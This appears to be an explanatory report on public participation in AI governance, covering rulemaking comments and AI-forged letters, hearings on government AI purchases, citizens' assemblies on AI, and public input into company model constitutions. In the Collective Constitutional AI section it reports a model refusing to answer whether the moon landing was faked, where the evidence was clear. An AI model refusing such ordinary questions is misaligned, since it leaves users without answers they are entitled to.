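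Those figures are much higher than the chance that a given comment will change a rule, because they exclude comments on provisions that the agency left alone. The team could link only about 18% of all comments to any agency response. In Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues summarise, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court. A commenter whose letter is cited in a final rule knows that the agency addressed it, but should check the text to see whether the rule changed.

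More comments do not reliably bring more change. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tracked individual requirements in EPA rules from proposal to final version. Requirements that drew at least five commenters changed 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But when they compared requirements within the same rule, they could not distinguish the difference from chance, so controversial rules may simply change more. Most of the changed requirements had drawn no comments.

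Agencies also do not seem to count comments for and against. In the same study, the EPA revised 68% of the requirements that had at least one supporter and 62% of those that had at least one opponent, which is not a clear difference. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency that receives ten thousand copies of a form letter may therefore have to answer only one point.

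Campaigners still want large numbers of comments because journalists report the totals. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the total on Regulations.gov, because the comment form asked how many people an attached file represented and the site added the answer to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one count from 310 to over a million in a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. News reports credited a proposal on federal grants with 500,000 comments when it had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September.

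### AI-written and forged comments

AI makes it easy to produce thousands of letters that make the same point in different words, which officials cannot group as easily as copies of a form letter. In the clearest documented case, a 2019 experiment, Harvard student Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them.

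The evidence in later cases is less clear. In June 2025 the air quality board for much of Southern California voted 7 to 5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. Board staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

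CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters and that the three people might have forgotten. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, since agenda items usually drew only a handful of comments. But the consultant who ran the campaign said nearly 40 local governments had also opposed the fees, so the board might have rejected them anyway.

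A campaign against air quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area used a similar platform, and ten people denied writing letters that carried their names. The business group behind it also denied using AI. In both places there is better evidence that someone used people's names without permission than that AI wrote anything.

California responded with Senate Bill 1159, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists as signed and entered into the state's statutes on 30 September. The law forbids knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a real person contacted an agency, and agencies do not have to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). A California Assembly analysis of the bill notes that an earlier state law against deceptive bots covered only sales and elections. People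 can still use a chatbot to help write their own comments. Because the new ban applies only when AI is used, it might not have covered either air-quality campaign if the organisers' denials are true.

New Mexico's environment department learned that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on air permits for Project Jupiter, a data centre, might be fraudulent. Some of the people named had met canvassers for the project, so AI may not have been involved. The department gave its records to the attorney general, who was already investigating, and began sending confirmation emails that let people disown a comment, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). This would catch a forger who used a stranger's real email address, but not one who left the address out or made up a new one.

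Forged letters are probably more dangerous when sent to a local board than in federal rulemaking. A federal agency that receives 20,000 versions of the same argument only has to answer it once, but board members who treat letters as a sign of public opinion may change their votes.

Agencies are also using AI. At least seven federal agencies have reported using it to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Department of Transportation has planned to have Google's Gemini do 80% to 90% of the work of writing its rules. Ascher warns that agencies that rely too heavily on such tools face legal risk, because judges will still look for mistakes in the reasoning.

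### Petitions

Signing a petition is easier than writing a comment, but a petition usually gives officials less to respond to. On the British Parliament's website, a petition needs five supporters before staff check and publish it. The government must reply to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, a committee of MPs considers the petition for a debate, which does not bind the government. Petitions that reach 100,000 signatures are almost always debated, according to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*.

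A 2025 petition asked for an urgent citizens' assembly on AI and for the government to enact everything the assembly recommended. According to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, it closed on 24 September with 85 signatures, less than 1% of the number needed for a reply. Very few people can have heard of the petition, so the low count is poor evidence that the British public opposes such an assembly. A petitioner needs an organisation or a mailing list ready before the petition opens. The subject must also be something Parliament or the government is responsible for, so a petition can ask for a law on chatbots but not for one company to change its chatbot.

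The United States has a less well-known kind of petition that needs only one signature. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, anyone with an interest can ask an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. An agency that refuses must normally explain why, and a court can review the refusal, though judges give agencies a lot of leeway. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and in 2007, eight years after the petition, the Supreme Court ruled that its reasons were inadequate.

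### What three governments did with comments on AI

Most governments that have consulted the public on AI were not writing a binding rule, so they did not have to respond. Aaronson and Moreno's October 2025 comparison covers one such consultation in each of three countries.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap | Models that anyone can download |
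| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 public | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of public responses) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| Next largest | Firms (24%) | Private sector (25%) | Firms (9%) |
| Publicity | Website, discussion paper, live events | Website and social media | Speeches and official notice |
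| Sign of use | Report linking concerns to planned measures | General claim of improvement | General statement of having listened |

The consultations drew about one response for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and one million Americans. A small set of responses can be useful if it contains good evidence, but it cannot measure public opinion. The share of Colombia's responses that came from individuals is hard to compare with the other countries' shares because its form sorted people by the sector they worked in. Only three of Colombia's 73 responses came from civil society organisations.

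Colombia's consultation was the easiest to miss. The science ministry released a draft roadmap two days before comments opened but did not include it with the invitation, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry announced the consultation on social media only five days before the deadline. It published the final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones, but the roadmap did not identify any resulting changes.

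In the United States, an official announced one consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks, where many listeners already followed AI policy. The notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. The agency's later report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments affected its conclusions.

Australia ran a better consultation. It lasted about two months and, partly by coincidence, overlapped with an official inquiry's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The overlap may have made more people want to respond. In January 2024 the government published a report on the responses and answered points from the software company Salesforce, an insurance group and an anonymous individual, among others. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards.

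Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed policy as a result. That conclusion is a little harsh on Australia, which at least let people trace a concern to a planned measure. The comparison also relies mainly on published documents, which may miss changes that officials made without announcing them. But people who comment cannot see those changes either, so they have little reason to comment again.

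### Public hearings and the AI systems governments buy

The decisions that affect people most directly are often purchases, as when a county buys software to score families or a police force buys face recognition. Purchases do not normally go through notice and comment. If the public has a say, it is usually at a council or board hearing, where each speaker gets a few minutes. Laws such as California's guarantee the chance to speak at public meetings, but officials can vote without responding to the speakers.

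Speakers will do better to come before the council signs the contract. Councils usually post the agenda some days ahead. It should list any contract that needs a vote, and the attached documents may show the price, supplier and intended use. Speakers can give the clerk a written copy of their remarks and ask for it to be kept with the record.

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined what happens to public objections once they reach such a process. They read 22 documents, including contracts, policies, evaluations, ordinances and meeting reports, about three systems. They noted whether the documents quoted residents directly, and looked for objections people had made elsewhere that were missing from the official documents.

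Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool scores the family's risk to help staff decide whether to investigate. The county said community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings about the project. The participants it named were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents names an affected family as a participant.

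In separate research, affected families had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered or rejected this objection. The county's evaluations measured the tool's accuracy and racial gaps in its results. Those measures are important, but they do not settle whether a county should score families this way.

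Detroit's Project Green Light connects cameras at local businesses to the police. The police signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at several hearings before the council voted to extend the contract in September 2020, eight months after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

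In 2021 the opponents won a Detroit ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. But the ordinance lets the police bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy, and said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning.

### Does record-keeping filter out refusal?

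Pandey and Saxena blame what they call the legibility trap. An agency that has to prove it consulted people keeps records, and it chooses the categories for those records before anyone speaks. It might count meetings and attendance and sort comments by theme. A request for better data security fits these categories and becomes a task for someone. An objection such as "Do not use this system" does not fit, so officials leave it out or list it as one preference among many. On this theory, friendlier meetings and more detailed records will not help, because officials will keep sorting objections into the same categories.

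After residents of Oakland, California, organised against a city surveillance centre, the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. It later passed an ordinance that requires the commission to review any new surveillance technology, and the city council to approve it, before the police can acquire it. The council can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

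Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four features. The power to refuse was in the law before any particular purchase came up, and the reviewing body was independent of the police. The city had to justify the technology, rather than residents having to prove it harmful. The police also had to report on its use every year. Oakland has used the power to refuse at least once, in 2019, when it banned city departments from using face recognition.

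Oakland's residents had won the right to a review, but the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, so it still depended on the police for information. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

The study's evidence for a filter is weaker than its evidence that objections had little effect. Documents can show that an objection is missing from the official account, but they rarely show why. Allegheny's managers may never have heard the objection about poverty, or they may have discussed it, rejected it and left it out. Interviews, emails and full minutes might show which happened. Pandey and Saxena chose documents to study what officials put on record, but that choice makes it hard to tell a fault in record-keeping from ordinary disagreement.

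Disagreement explains the Detroit case at least as well. Petty's objection reached the council, and Tate gave a reason for voting the other way. The study's source for that debate is a news report by WDET, a local radio station. Journalists choose which remarks to quote, so the report is poor evidence of what the council's own record left out.

The contrast with Oakland has a similar problem. Pandey and Saxena compare the wording of Oakland's ordinance, which binds the council, with a question-and-answer sheet in which Allegheny describes its own efforts. Publicity material seldom imposes duties as laws do, so the wording would differ even if both places treated residents alike. Oakland's requirement that its council approve each purchase is much better evidence than the difference in wording.

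The study also cannot show how common the problem is, because it covers three cities and counties chosen for their differences. Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if even one well-designed consultation had given residents real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. If record-keeping is the problem, an agency could publish every request not to use a system, along with its answer, as Pandey and Saxena recommend. If officials disagree with the objectors, publishing the requests would make the disagreement more visible but would not change the decision. A law requiring a public vote before any purchase helps in both cases, though the council could still approve the purchase.

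By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed this kind of surveillance ordinance, and civil liberties groups circulate a model text that residents can take to their own council. Experience in Detroit and Oakland suggests settling two details before an ordinance passes. Someone other than the police should define the emergency exception, which should have an expiry date, and the reviewing body should have paid staff and a right to see the documents.

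## Running a citizens' assembly on AI

Hearings and consultations mostly attract people who already care about the subject. A citizens' assembly instead chooses its members by lot, so nobody can apply to join. Someone who wants an assembly on AI has to persuade a government, council or university to hold one, and can then press the organiser on the choices that determine how useful it will be. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from the non-profit DemocracyNext, explains the steps for both organisers and campaigners.

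In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to discuss AI. Demoscan, an association that specialises in selection by lot, designed and ran the process. Belgium had held a national assembly on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The table draws on both assemblies' final reports, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Une vision citoyenne sur l’intelligence artificielle au sein de l’Union européenne* (2024).

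| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends, February to April | Two weekends in November |
| Task | Describe how AI should develop in the EU | Choose the main issues and propose responses |
| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |

### Setting the question

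The organiser has to decide how broad a question to ask. A narrow question, such as whether police may use live face recognition, produces an answer that officials must either accept or reject. A broad one lets members raise problems the organiser had not thought of, but the answers may be vague. The Swiss members chose their own issues, and one of their proposals, to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers, would be hard to check because it doesn't specify the measures.

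The Belgian organisers asked for a vision of AI's future rather than recommendations, because they feared that specific advice would be out of date within months. That was a reasonable worry, but it is even harder to hold a government to a vision than to specific advice. The assembly also came too late to influence the EU's AI Act, the most important European law on its subject, because negotiators had already settled it when the members first met.

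The question put to an assembly can also assume its own answer. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens’ assembly needs* (2026), a post on a Northern Irish politics blog, criticises a proposed assembly on Irish unity because the bill behind it was about planning for reunification, which gave unionists good reason to stay away. An assembly on how to speed up the use of AI would have the same fault, since people who want less AI would have little reason to attend.

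### Drawing members by lot

Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office gave the organisers 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a link to a short questionnaire about AI and could volunteer for the assembly. The organisers got 734 replies, and 177 of those people, about one in 40 of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days.

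The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, because a simple lottery would have produced a group that was unusual in the same ways as the volunteers. They then weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to all the targets at once. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

The weighting corrected some of the imbalance. People with university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People who placed themselves on the right, at 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group. That was three of the 37 members who gave their position, and an exact match would have been about four. The canton of Jura supplied eight of the 40 members, though it has less than 4% of the region's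 people. The organisers point out that a few refusals can easily distort a group this small.

The most important choice at this stage is which traits to balance. The Swiss organisers asked about opinion of AI in their questionnaire but did not list it among their targets. People who will spend two weekends discussing AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually afraid of it, so targets for opinion would have made the result harder for either side to dismiss.

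Belgium's organisers worked harder on attendance. They phoned every member, paid for hotel rooms for those who lived far away and let everyone speak their own language. All 60 members came to the first weekend, and only three later dropped out. The organisers also aimed for 34% of members to be aged 16 to 24, far above that group's share of the population.

A lottery can only choose people who are on the list it draws from. The Irish Citizens' Assembly recruits by postal address, and its *Selection of members* acknowledges gaps in thinly populated areas where many homes share an address.

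### Why 40 people are not a small poll

If 20 of 40 members support a proposal, it is tempting to conclude that half the public would. Pollsters describe the uncertainty with a margin of error, usually one wide enough to cover the true figure in 95% of random samples. For a share *p* among *n* people, the margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a 50% share among 40 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 40) = 0.155, or about 15 points either way. An even split in the assembly would be consistent with public support anywhere from about 35% to 65%. For the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 734) = 0.036, or under 4 points.

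Both figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone picked at random takes part. Only about 10% of the people who received the Swiss letter replied. The organisers thought the technical subject had put off some people who felt they knew too little.

Even a perfectly representative assembly would differ from a poll, because its members give their views after days of study and argument. In the Swiss questionnaire, 31% said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI, and 27% did not know. The assembly proposed a new federal office for AI and described what it would do. The assembly's reasons and the details of its proposal are more useful than the percentage of members in favour.

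### Choosing the experts

Most members arrive knowing little about AI policy, so whoever picks the speakers has the most influence over the result. At EPFL, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center that organised the assembly, gave the introductory lecture. He explained how AI works, what data and energy it needs, and what Swiss projects were doing. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and data security. On the second day, assembly members put questions to Salathé again and to Olga Baranova of the Swiss group CH++. The final report names no speaker from a trade union, an AI company or a group opposed to AI.

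The members proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples of recipients included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. EPFL had a conflict of interest, even if its lectures were fair, because it was an organiser that taught the members and they then named it in their funding proposal. This does not prove that anyone steered them. In the questionnaire before the assembly, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

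In an exit survey of 39 members, respondents rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. They evidently felt fairly treated, but beginners cannot easily notice what a lecturer has left out.

Belgium had a better safeguard in its supervisory committee of specialists in AI, public affairs and citizens' assemblies. The committee met four times. Assembly members tried out 15 uses of AI on the first day and wrote down their own questions, which the organisers asked speakers to address. An organiser could go further by having known opponents agree on the list of speakers and by letting members call their own witnesses.

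Members of both assemblies viewed AI more favourably afterwards. In Belgium, average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the members' own report warned of threats to many occupations. Members may have lost unfounded fears or heard too much from people who like AI. Neither assembly had a comparison group that heard different speakers, so the surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

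### Deliberating and voting

The Swiss members worked mainly in small groups and agreed their own rules for discussion, including equal speaking time. By the end of the first weekend they had sorted their concerns into eight clusters, partly by voting on preferences. On the third day they merged some clusters, dropped one as a separate subject and kept five. Five groups then each set objectives for one issue. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where it had to choose. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while the members watched, which made it difficult for an organiser to change the meaning afterwards.

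The information an organiser publishes about disagreement among members affects how far outsiders can trust the result. The Swiss report gives no vote totals, so a reader cannot tell whether a proposal passed by 38 to 2 or by 21 to 19. Members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11, but a member can be satisfied with a report and still dislike several things in it.

The Belgian members voted on each key message separately. Nearly all of them supported every one, and the organisers printed the dissenters' reasons. One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage, arguing that the cost would fall mainly on research and that it is unclear whether the polluter is the user or the designer. A minister reading this learns the members' strongest objection as well as the majority view.

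### Handing over the recommendations

Besides the federal office and the research money, the Swiss members wanted a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more support for people who have to change careers. They proposed a label for work made by humans and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. They also asked for an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a federal task force on cybercrime. One proposal would increase funding for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person.

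No public authority had promised to answer these proposals, and EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions no reply from the federal government or the cantons. Salathé hopes to extend the process to the rest of Switzerland. A ministry organised the Belgian assembly, but its members also ended by asking for follow-up, writing that they had done their part and expected decision-makers to do theirs.

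An organiser with political authority can settle how the recommendations will be handled before the first meeting. The Irish Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies* describes how this works in Ireland. The government proposes each assembly and parliament formally establishes it. A parliamentary committee usually examines the recommendations, and the government then says which ones it accepts and how it will carry them out. The recommendations are not binding, but the public can see which ones the government rejects.

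In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving people chosen by lot more power than that. A council of 100 Americans would study AI for three months, then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Developers that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. No law would force them to, but few would want to lose the contracts. There would still be a problem with who picks the experts, because specialists from government and the AI industry would compile the council's training materials, and developers would supply some of the constitutions it chooses from.

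### Where the Irish and Edinburgh calls stand

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has twice asked for a citizens' assembly. The first request was among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report, in December 2025, as Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reported. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, gave the proposed title as the Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology. The committee repeated the request in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, called on the government to act.

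The government has set up other bodies instead. In October it planned a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026) reported that the government was also bringing trade unions and others into a forum on jobs. Ministers run the first body, and the second is for organised interests, so neither is a substitute for a citizens' assembly. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). His party is in the governing coalition, but the government does not appear to have agreed.

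Even a promise from the Irish government might not be enough to ensure that an assembly takes place. The previous coalition's programme included four assemblies, and all except the one on education had taken place by May 2024, according to an official answer in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024).

The call for a permanent UK assembly on AI and society came out of a one-day event that the University of Edinburgh held in March 2026, according to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* (2026). The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public, so the event was not itself a citizens' assembly. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* mentions no reply from the UK government.

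### Do ordinary people know enough?

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic case against relying on the public's judgement. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that the modern world is too large and complicated for people to know directly, so they react to simplified pictures of it in their heads. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he added that no citizen could have an informed opinion on every public question, and that democratic theory was wrong to expect it. He wanted trained insiders to govern and the public to step in only occasionally to support or oppose them.

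The philosopher Jason Brennan takes the argument further in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues or question their biases. Brennan compares them to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant has a right to a competent jury, and in Brennan's view citizens have a similar right not to be governed by incompetent decisions. He therefore takes seriously the idea of giving more political power to people who know more.

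John Dewey, the American philosopher, answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He argued that only the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, even though the shoemaker knows how to mend it. He also thought that experts who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. In his view, most people do not have to be able to investigate an issue themselves, as long as they can judge what the findings mean for their common life. The Swiss assembly asked its members to make roughly that kind of judgment.

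Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of the most able people. She relies partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which very able problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while someone with a different approach can find the next step. But the model assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution when they see it, which often isn't true of technical questions about AI.

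Part of Brennan's argument does not apply to assemblies. Each Swiss member was one of 40 people rather than one of millions, and had four days set aside for the subject, so paying attention was worthwhile. The remaining objection is that four days may be too short.

One Swiss proposal gives that objection some support. The members suggested that a label for human-made work could rely on an encrypted digital signature, perhaps using a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a human made the work, because anyone could sign a chatbot's essay. An engineer could have explained this quickly. The proposals on retraining and on support for people who lose their jobs depend much more on what society owes those people, a question on which an engineer has no special authority.

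In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose that an assembly take on the much harder job of reporting whether AI companies and governments are keeping to a slower pace of development. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would rather catch a stag together, but each hunter chases a hare for fear that the others will do so first. Companies and governments might accept a slower pace if they could trust their rivals to keep to it. The assembly would be global and independent of both, so that all sides could believe its reports. Its members would need technical inspectors to tell them whether a company was complying, so the assembly could be no more reliable than the inspectors' information.

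### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. Suppose a question has one right answer, each person has the same chance of finding it, and people make mistakes independently. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one member.

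For 41 members, an odd number that rules out ties, at least 21 have to be right. Adding up the chances of 21, 22 and so on up to 41 correct votes gives these results:

| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 41 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 26% | Under 0.1% |

Both sides of the argument about competence can use the theorem. A large group is very reliable if its members are slightly better than a coin toss, but adding members makes the group less reliable if they are slightly worse, perhaps because they share a misunderstanding. Better briefings can move members from worse than a coin toss to better than one.

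But a briefing that everyone hears also makes the members' judgments less independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the briefing is sound, and each member is right 70% of the time after a sound briefing but only 20% of the time after a misleading one. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the members now tend to be wrong together. A majority of the 41 members is almost always right after a sound briefing and almost never after a misleading one, so it is right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% if their judgments were independent. A thousand members would do no better, because they would all have heard the same speakers.

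Discussion has a similar effect when one confident member persuades the rest. Organisers can reduce this effect by having different groups hear different experts before they meet, and by asking members to write down their views before the debate. The theorem does not apply to questions without a right answer, such as how much privacy to give up for safer streets.

### How often governments adopt the recommendations

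France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 is the best-known test. According to Slugger O'Toole, the French authorities implemented about 58% of its 149 proposals in full or in part, but this figure comes from a blog and counts a heavily diluted proposal the same as one adopted whole. In early 2021, the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

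Slugger O'Toole attributes the convention's influence to political backing and money. President Macron launched it himself, and its budget was about ten times that of the British climate assembly, which parliamentary committees had commissioned. A university-run assembly on AI has neither that backing nor a comparable budget.

Ireland's citizens' assemblies have had both quick and slow results. The assembly of 2016 and 2017 recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. The question was narrow, and changing the constitution required a public vote. In a later exchange on Marc Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, the prime minister told parliament that governments had carried out many assembly recommendations but did not have to accept every one.

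The assembly on drug use has waited longer for a decision. In its 2024 report, it recommended a health-led approach to people caught with drugs for personal use. A parliamentary committee backed decriminalisation in its final report in 2026, but the government had not yet decided, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ireland considers health-led approach as committee pushes for drug possession decriminalisation*. At that pace, an assembly on AI that reported in 2027 would still be waiting for a decision in 2029.

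## Giving the public a say in the rules companies set for AI models

An AI company can change how its model behaves without new legislation, whereas a citizens' assembly may wait years for a government to act. Large developers write documents that describe the behaviour they want. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). These documents cover questions such as whether a chatbot should write political propaganda or contradict a user who believes a conspiracy theory.

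Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how its model, Claude, should behave, and uses it at several stages of training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that build products on Claude, and ranks those businesses' instructions above those of users. Members of the public are included in this ranking only as users, who rank lowest.

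An organiser can bring in public views by collecting statements about how a model should behave and letting people vote on them. Software then groups people who vote alike, which shows whether a statement has support across groups or only in the largest one. The organiser turns the popular statements into rules, uses them to train a model or revise an existing document, and compares the result with the old version.

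### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went through all these steps in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles gathered from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. The team left out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because people in earlier trials had sent in off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

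Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed statements that training could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists another, which would have kept AI away from people with a criminal record. These decisions kept the exercise practical but prevented participants from voting on who should have access to the model.

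Polis found two groups of voters, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

consensus score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, even though about 79% of all participants agree. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group.

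*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose also govern everyone else. The scoring partly addresses this objection because the smaller group could block a statement, but it doesn't protect a minority scattered across both groups. It also filters out the hardest questions. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues gave the model no guidance on what to do when principles conflict.

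The team then rewrote the statements as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, one AI model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from those choices. The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic.

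About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, a difference that Anthropic calls clear but small. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

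The public's model was also more likely to answer when the evidence was clear. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists say it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion.

None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. This gap is serious because a public vote on a rule has little effect if training does not make the model follow it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

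In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company has not announced adopting any other principle from the public's list.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with an 84-page constitution in January 2026. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out that Anthropic openly accepts that its document, unlike a legal constitution, does not come from the governed.

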